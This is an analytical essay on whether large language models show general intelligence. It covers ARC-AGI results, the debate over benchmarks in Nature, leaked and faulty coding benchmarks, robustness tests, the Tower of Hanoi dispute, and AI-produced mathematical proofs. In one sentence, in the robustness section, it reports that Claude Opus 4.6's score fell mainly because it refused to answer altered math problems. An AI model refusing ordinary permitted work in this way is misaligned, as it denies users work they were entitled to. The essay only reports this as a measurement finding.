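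Scores can also understate a model's understanding. When the problems were given to o3 as images, it solved only 29.2% of them but correctly described the intended rule for 40.0%. It often found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles and tested each rule on ten grids to check whether newer models had found it. The best openly available model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either knew a rule perfectly or failed completely, its two percentages would be equal. If the best model's mistakes were scattered at random over all the grids, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The models seem to grasp some rules reliably and many others unreliably.

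Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of puzzles clustered by operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles' rules were quite different. This is some evidence that the models form abstractions, though it doesn't show that they use them to reach their answers.

### Did the old recipe work, or did it need something new?

Chollet thinks the ARC results show that scaling up pretraining failed and that test-time adaptation succeeded. His evidence against pretraining alone is strong, since a 50,000-fold increase in pretraining scale raised scores by about ten points, and o3 then raised them by more than sixty. But these results don't show that scale was unimportant, because a model may need to be large to benefit from long reasoning.

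The results from Mondorf and colleagues help separate the two. These four models from Alibaba all reason before they answer. The number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% |

Larger models did better within each generation. But the newer 9-billion-parameter model scored three times as high as the older 32-billion-parameter model. Something other than size must have improved between the generations, although it could be anything from better reinforcement learning to more training on similar puzzles.

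Defenders of LLMs can reply that extending existing training methods was enough. The successful systems still generate tokens, and companies already used reinforcement learning to train them. If "scaled next-token prediction" is defined broadly enough to include these systems, the ARC results are strong evidence that LLMs can discover unfamiliar rules. The results don't support the narrower claim that pretraining alone would have been enough. Outsiders also can't rule out that OpenAI added something quite different to Astra.

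When Astra can write code, its approach looks a lot like the program synthesis that Chollet said was missing. In the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Chollet may have been right that a system needs to build new programs as it works, but wrong to doubt that a language model could learn to do so.

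### Were the models trained for the test?

Companies may also have trained their models to solve this kind of puzzle. *PotARCin* cites reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. This makes the format and typical rules of the private puzzles familiar to a model, though it doesn't give the model their answers.

Beger and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 was overfitted to the original format by replacing the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as "!" and "?" while keeping the rules the same. The table gives the average of two runs for each version.

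| Public evaluation puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% |

The model's score fell by about a sixth on the older test and a third on the newer one. Familiarity with the digits therefore explains part of its success, but the model kept most of its ability after the change. The researchers call the study preliminary.

*PotARCin* tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the puzzle's rule in other ways. The model has to write a program for the rule, recognise valid examples, create a new one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible input. Three leading commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84% to 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the usual way. These three and two other models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles, depending on the model.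 On 50 newly written puzzles, the range was 1% to 8%.

Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 87% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about half the time. The researchers also mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort and had no formal human results for comparison. But they found cases where a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke that rule in another test. A person who understood the rule would probably slip less often.

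Claude Opus 5 is the main model suspected of having trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed it after the games' format became public. ARC Prize credited its jump to 30.2% on the benchmark to better logical reasoning, while The Decoder suggests that training on similar puzzles may have contributed. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what Anthropic trained the model on.

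Such training would make a score a weaker measure of how well a model copes with novelty, but the model would still have to work out the rules of each new game. Memorised answers can't easily explain Astra's near-perfect score on games that ARC Prize had kept unpublished. Testing Astra on games that differ from ARC's in format as well as in rules would be more informative.

### What Chollet predicted and what he has changed

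Chollet wrote in his 2025 textbook that more layers and more data would not solve the fundamental problems of deep learning, and the results of models with only pretraining support him. He also wrote that fully solving ARC-AGI-2 would require something beyond the test-time adaptation of the time, and he expected program synthesis to take off over the next few decades. Models passed 90% on that test 16 months after its release. It is hard to judge whether they needed something new without knowing how companies trained them, but progress was much faster than his timescale of decades suggests.

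He conceded that o3 had some fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), but said its results felt "more like cracking a code with a supercomputer" than like nimble human reasoning. That objection was reasonable when o3 cost $20,000 a puzzle, but it is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solves similar puzzles at negligible cost.

In March 2026, Chollet argued that a true AGI shouldn't need people to guide it through a particular task. In a July reply to OpenAI, he accepted general memory features, provided the settings and costs are clearly reported, even if this makes companies harder to compare. He also reviewed ARC Prize's September report, which calls Astra a step change in what leading models can do. In a statement published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

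ARC Prize nevertheless says of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". By its definition, an AGI could learn every skill that people can learn, and do so just as efficiently. The games cover only a small part of that, because they have fixed goals and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize had said before any model came close to a perfect score that such a score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

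## Does success on benchmarks show general intelligence?

ARC Prize denies that a near-perfect score on its games proves AGI. Other researchers think a wide enough range of successes is sufficient evidence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026). *Nature* later published a reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. The two sides disagree about what we can infer about a system from a high score.

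### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They see no sharp threshold for it, though people clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't. We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues would treat machines the same way. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

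Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. If a system converses well, solves olympiad problems and writes working software, one general ability may explain all three better than three unrelated tricks. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
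- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is irrelevant because few humans reach it.

The evidence for the first tier is weaker than it looks. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human. A perfect imitation would only have matched the real people, so the judges' mistaken ideas about how people write must explain the difference. The argument therefore depends mostly on the expert tier.

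Chen and colleagues also answer the usual objections.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| LLMs have no world model | Having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |
| LLMs have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as always accurate but speaking only when asked, would count as intelligent |
| LLMs have no body | People would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
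| LLMs make things up | People have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently |
| LLMs need too much data | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took a single year |

The answer about bodies fits poorly with their definition of AGI. Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. If AGI means doing almost everything humans do, excluding those tasks needs a better reason than avoiding bias towards humans. The answer works if we restrict AGI to mental work, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

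The oracle shows that a system can be knowledgeable without initiative. But another commenter, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals when a situation changes, which an oracle that waits for questions can't do. The chess example is convincing for a fixed skill, but not for work that keeps changing.

### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply, accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing performance with intelligence. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and leave out real-world context, and that developers can train models on the test questions or close imitations of them. They also say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that people have since weakened the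 definition.

They also argue that very different processes can produce the same answer. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a study of how humans and LLMs rate news sources, the two often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

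Both examples support better testing more than looking beyond behaviour. We know that pigeons lack flexible reasoning because they fail at other tasks. The news study likewise found a difference in what the models wrote, and a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would detect it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but that definition measures intelligence only by the rewards a system earns, so it supports their demand for breadth but not their demand for the right kind of process.

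The reply's economic evidence is even weaker. The reply cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms report meaningful returns. The estimate is a forecast, and firms may see little return because they are slow to make use of a capable worker, whether human or AI.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, takes a stricter view. He argues that a large enough look-up table could handle any typed conversation without having any intelligence, and that it doesn't matter if the table would be larger than the visible universe. When asked whether any performance could be good enough on its own for him to call a system intelligent, he said no, so test scores can't refute his position. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the opposite assumption, that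 performance can be enough, to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing. A company deciding whether to give a machine a job can ignore this disagreement as long as the machine keeps performing well.

Maudlin's other point, which matters even to a functionalist, is that the same answer is weaker evidence of understanding from a machine than from a person, because developers have spent years making machines that produce human-like answers. At a grocer's, a quick look is enough to tell that something is an apple. If we knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples, the same look would be much weaker evidence.

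### What a high score is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a high benchmark score should change our estimate that a system has general intelligence. As an illustration, suppose we give a system a 0.2 probability of having general intelligence, and it then scores high on a well-known benchmark. Suppose we also think that a system with general intelligence would score that high with probability 0.9, and that one without it would do so with probability 0.6, helped by leaked questions and narrow training.

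probability after the score = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The score barely changes our view. But if the test is truly new, a system without general intelligence might have only a 0.05 probability of doing well on it. The same calculation would then put the probability that a high-scoring system has general intelligence at 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82.

| Test | High score if general | High score if not | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
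|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known benchmark | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Truly new test | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

A general system does equally well on both tests, so they differ as evidence of general intelligence only in the chance that a non-general system would get the same score. Most of the dispute in *Nature* is about how large that chance is.

It also affects how evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues are right that it does accumulate. If ten well-known benchmarks were independent, high scores on all of them would raise the probability of general intelligence from 0.2 to 0.94. But if the same narrow training produced all ten scores, the last nine would add almost nothing.

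Chen and colleagues say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That's true, but we do so because we already know a great deal about people. Melanie Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that exams for humans are written on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books or large portions of the internet. A law graduate who passes the bar exam almost certainly has other abilities that lawyers need, but a model with the same mark may not, so it isn't prejudice to demand more evidence for the model.

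Benchmark scores can't persuade someone who is already certain that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that a model learns from past data and is reliable only if the future resembles that data statistically, and that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition. But people also have only the past to learn from, and they cope. The argument therefore also requires that nobody can build a model of how people cope, and a list of flawed benchmarks can't establish that.

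### A programming test with leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that developers of public software projects had already fixed. The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, wanted to know why progress had slowed.

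OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

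If those 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best models scored close to that, but some of them had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a required parameter that the problem description had left out, along with the software version that introduced it.

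OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and nobody knows the net effect. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

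OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human checks had found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers had found faults in 34.1%.

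Between 66% and 73% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least seven percentage points on broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, but by either count there are too few of these to explain the whole difference. The model must also have passed some tasks whose instructions were misleading or incomplete, or whose tests required unstated details. It may have guessed well from the surrounding code or seen the answers before.

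Landgrebe and Smith cite the early 23% score on SWE-bench Pro as evidence that models do badly once leaks are removed, though they concede the tasks were also harder. The later rise to 80.3% weakens their example, but the faults in the test make that rise hard to interpret too.

Leaks are hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no reliable way to detect every kind. One check hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Knowing the subject helps little, because many wrong options are possible. A model that restores the exact wording, as some commercial models did, has probably seen the question.

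### Do models fail when a problem changes slightly?

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, into templates whose details they could vary. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and adding one irrelevant clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. In an example given in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count, but a solver who subtracts them gets 185.

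Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 openly available models on the versions without added clauses in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, using statistics that account for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models' performance changed by more than chance could explain. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which would make the arithmetic harder for anyone. Among the eight, some models lost track of which number belonged to what, and others made arithmetic mistakes.

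This is a good reply to the claim that small changes to names and numbers expose a general inability to reason. It doesn't account for the errors caused by irrelevant clauses, because larger numbers don't explain why a model would subtract the small kiwis from the total.

Stronger models now handle such changes much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of alteration to the same 100 problems at increasing strengths. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material. The stronger models also mostly coped with changes of wording and layout. These results are clearly better than those in *MathRobust-LV* (2025), where every model tested lost accuracy on the altered school problems.

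*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Scores for openly available models fell far more, and some of these models scored zero on problems altered in certain ways. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to do 52% worse, but mostly because it refused to answer.

The school problems were good evidence about many models of 2024, but judging the best models of 2026 requires newer results, which show a much smaller weakness.

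### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a temporary resting place. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves:

- 7 disks: 127 moves
- 8 disks: 255 moves
- 15 disks: 32,767 moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. On this puzzle, the models succeeded with few disks but failed at around eight, even though the method is the same for any number. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest versions than on somewhat easier ones. Many readers took these results as proof that reasoning models don't really reason.

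The critics replied that the models had to write out every move, so one slip could ruin a long answer. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), some of the problems had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models did very well on the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program that prints the moves. Those tests were preliminary, though, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory.

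Slips on individual moves can't explain every failure. With its usual settings, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which would require getting each of the 255 moves right about 99.3% of the time. At that accuracy, it should solve a 24-move puzzle 85% of the time. Yet in *The Illusion of Thinking*, it broke down on a 24-move checker-jumping puzzle and an 11-move river-crossing puzzle.

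A plausible explanation in the *Comment* is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas a shorter puzzle may require a search through many possible moves. Hanoi may also be much more common in training text. If so, the study found that the models of 2025 were bad at searching through unfamiliar puzzles, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than an inability to reason. Models that can run their own programs can get around this weakness, as Astra did by writing a program to find routes through the mazes in ARC-AGI-3.

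### New problems and hard problems

AI systems have solved difficult problems that they couldn't have seen in training. This counts against the view that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Early results seemed to support that view. Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. But she also notes that AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, so those systems couldn't have memorised the solutions. They may have practised on thousands of similar problems, but human contestants practise this way too.

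FrontierMath shows how quickly scores on a very difficult test can rise. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a figure also given in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*.

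The two scores come from different versions of the test. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. Those errors can't account for most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as the whole test, and nobody could get credit for those, a perfect solver would still have scored 58% at launch.

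A score like Astra's is strong evidence of mathematical ability, since a system with only shallow tricks would be very unlikely to get it. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, because a system could be very good at problems with definite answers but poor at running a small shop. A test would have to be new and cover many kinds of work to raise the probability of AGI as much as in the second row of the Bayesian table.

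### Uneven abilities

Mitchell calls the uneven abilities of current systems "jagged" and gives several reasons why systems with high benchmark scores may not do as well at real work. One is that a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2018, researchers reported that a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often placed one beside the malignant ones.

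Results on tests of social reasoning are similarly uneven. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) compares two studies. In the first, GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most standard tests of understanding what others believe. In the second, language models did much worse once the questions were reworded. The studies are compatible, since the first measured accuracy on familiar kinds of question and the second measured how well that accuracy held up when the wording changed.

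Defenders can reply that people's abilities are uneven too. An excellent surgeon may be bad at chess, and Chen and colleagues stress that nobody masters every cognitive task. But human weaknesses are easier to predict than an LLM's. A Daily Nous reader pointed out that philosophy professors can say roughly which questions they are likely to get wrong, and thought an LLM's errors were completely unpredictable by comparison.

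A benchmark's accuracy score doesn't measure how predictable the errors are, which matters a great deal in practice. Suppose two assistants each get 5% of their cases wrong, so both score 95%. If one makes all her mistakes on tax questions, her manager needs to check only those. If the other's mistakes could be anywhere, the manager has to check everything, which may take as long as doing the work.

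Mitchell adds that a job is more than a set of separate tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would do better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, a radiologist has to work out how different tasks affect one another and adapt when something changes, so the shortage doesn't show that the machines read scans badly.

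### Perhaps the tasks needed less intelligence

When a machine succeeds at something that seemed to require general intelligence, we can conclude that the machine is more general than we thought, or that the task needed less general intelligence. Some people in AI safety who doubt that AGI is close stress the second conclusion. They point out that LLMs often don't behave like a person who understands a subject, even when they do well at tasks that a person couldn't do without understanding it.

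If a task turns out to be possible without general ability, success at it was never strong evidence of general intelligence. Chess is the standard precedent, and in the Bayesian example this means raising the figure of 0.05. But someone could make this argument after every success and never have to admit that any machine was intelligent. One safeguard is to test the abilities that usually accompany the skill in people. If a model can solve a physics problem about a ramp but can't explain what would happen if the ramp were longer, then solving the problem took less understanding than it would in a person. If it can do everything a good physicist does, it becomes much harder to argue that the task never required general ability.

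Even if LLMs can do many jobs without general intelligence, the economic effects could still be very large.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues complain that people demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries from machines, although most humans would fail such tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say enthusiasts lowered the standard by treating AGI as a matter of benchmark scores or economic value.

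Both complaints have some basis. If general intelligence required revolutionary discoveries, almost no human would qualify. But definitions have also become looser. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that carries its own expectations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Greg Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

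Replacing a test after a machine passes it is sometimes reasonable. If the questions leaked, or a narrow method was enough to pass, the test wasn't measuring what its designers had hoped. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test", a line quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He meant it as a starting point for discussing the tests, but someone who took it as a final definition could never conclude that a test failed to measure intelligence. Changing the standard becomes evasion when a critic won't say in advance what would count as success.

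By their own reasoning, Chen and colleagues should change their minds if leading models kept failing, across many fields, at new tasks that most adults can manage. A few odd mistakes wouldn't be enough, since people make those too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say current systems lack, among other things, robustness in unfamiliar situations, persistent goals and less dependence on human guidance. A system that worked for months in several unfamiliar jobs, with no special preparation and little supervision, would meet most of their demands. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still say it worked by the wrong process, but they would need to name something the process prevented it from doing.

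Bakshi argues that general intelligence has 23 separate requirements and that scaling alone can't meet them all. He makes five predictions, each tied to a named family of benchmarks and a result that would prove it wrong. His list of requirements is open to dispute, and he acknowledges that some of them may turn out not to be fundamental. But developers can try to produce one of those five results and hold him to what he said it would mean.

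## Have these systems discovered anything new?

Discovery is a better test than any exam of the claim that language models only repeat what they have read, because a model can't have copied a result that nobody had found before. But establishing that a result is new takes care. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

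Even a new result may consist entirely of old parts. It helps to separate three kinds of discovery:

- solving an open problem with methods that people in the field already use
- linking distant fields, by finding that a structure or method from one applies to a problem in the other
- forming a new concept or law, as Einstein did with general relativity

Linking fields is structural analogy, and a new law is a principle in the full sense. The boundaries between these kinds of discovery aren't sharp. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a famously hard problem may need only a small change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged work.

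### Problems chosen in advance

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that most evidence about AI and research mathematics doesn't come from controlled experiments. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose what an attempt cost or how much people helped, and it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to avoid these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult from 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The AI gets one attempt, $300 of computation and 72 hours, without internet access or human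 help.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all the attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
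| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed on all the others, including 56 that it tried two to five times each. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

These results are hard to explain as recitation. Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs of problem 126 use three different arguments, and that the six disproofs of problem 74 also use three. A model that had memorised an unpublished solution would be unlikely to produce three different ones. Erdős and his colleagues also suspected the opposite answer to problem 74, so a model that just continued their line of thought would have tried to prove the wrong answer.

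The set has since become much easier for AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. OpenAI published many of those solutions that month in a large release of proofs.

### A proof by counting

One of Astra's solutions is short enough to outline here. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. A tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. For example, a graph with 10 points and 11 edges should contain every tree with four points. Mathematicians had proved this conjecture, problem 548, only in special cases.

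According to the summary by Adamczewski and Bloom, the proof counts the same things in two ways:

1. Put the points of the graph in any order, and mark a later point that is joined to the first one. If the graph has m edges, there are 2m·(n − 1)! ways to do this. (The first and marked points can be the ends of any edge, either way round. The marked point can take any of n − 1 positions, and the others can go in any order.)
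2. Choose a tree T with k points. The number of ways is at most C(T) + (k − 2)·n!, where C(T) counts those in which the points up to the marked one contain a copy of T that starts at the first point.
3. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, so 2m·(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)·n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain T.

The hard part is the second step, which Astra proved by building the tree up from smaller ones. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting something in two ways is a standard method in this field, so the proof looks like a discovery of the first kind, a new arrangement of familiar tools. I see no sign in the summary of an analogy with a distant field. The proof is still good evidence that recombination can produce something valuable, since human experts had the same tools for more than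 sixty years without finding it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of them if all are correct. The true rate could be higher because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only results it judged significant.

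About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Lean checks only that a proof is valid for the statement as written in Lean, so a proof can pass even if that statement differs from the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched the original problems.

Earlier, in September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code meant to certify the proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

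Errors soon turned up in the October manuscripts too. OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain mistakes, possibly serious ones. It also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI garbage. Researchers also found that other people had already proved some of the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

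Experts have looked most closely at a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to what a standard formula predicts. The "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" requires only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

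OpenAI's model produced one manuscript with 7/8 as that number and another with the weaker figure 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* reports that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believes the 11/12 version is correct, and that people edited that manuscript for readability. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) explains that the proof needed only unsuspected connections between old concepts, including techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, although mathematicians had expected it to need new concepts. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

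An earlier AI proof seems to have linked more distant fields. Quanta Magazine describes a proof, apparently OpenAI's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. (The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.) Within days, people had used related techniques to solve other important problems, which suggests that the link was useful beyond this problem.

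### An analogy in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no readable proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). One team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026).

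The proof is especially relevant here because Alpöge describes its key step as a match between two fields. Polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite number system behave much like whole numbers, in that they can be added, multiplied and factored into primes. Mathematicians proved the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis for these polynomials in the twentieth century, and have long hoped to carry an argument over to whole numbers.

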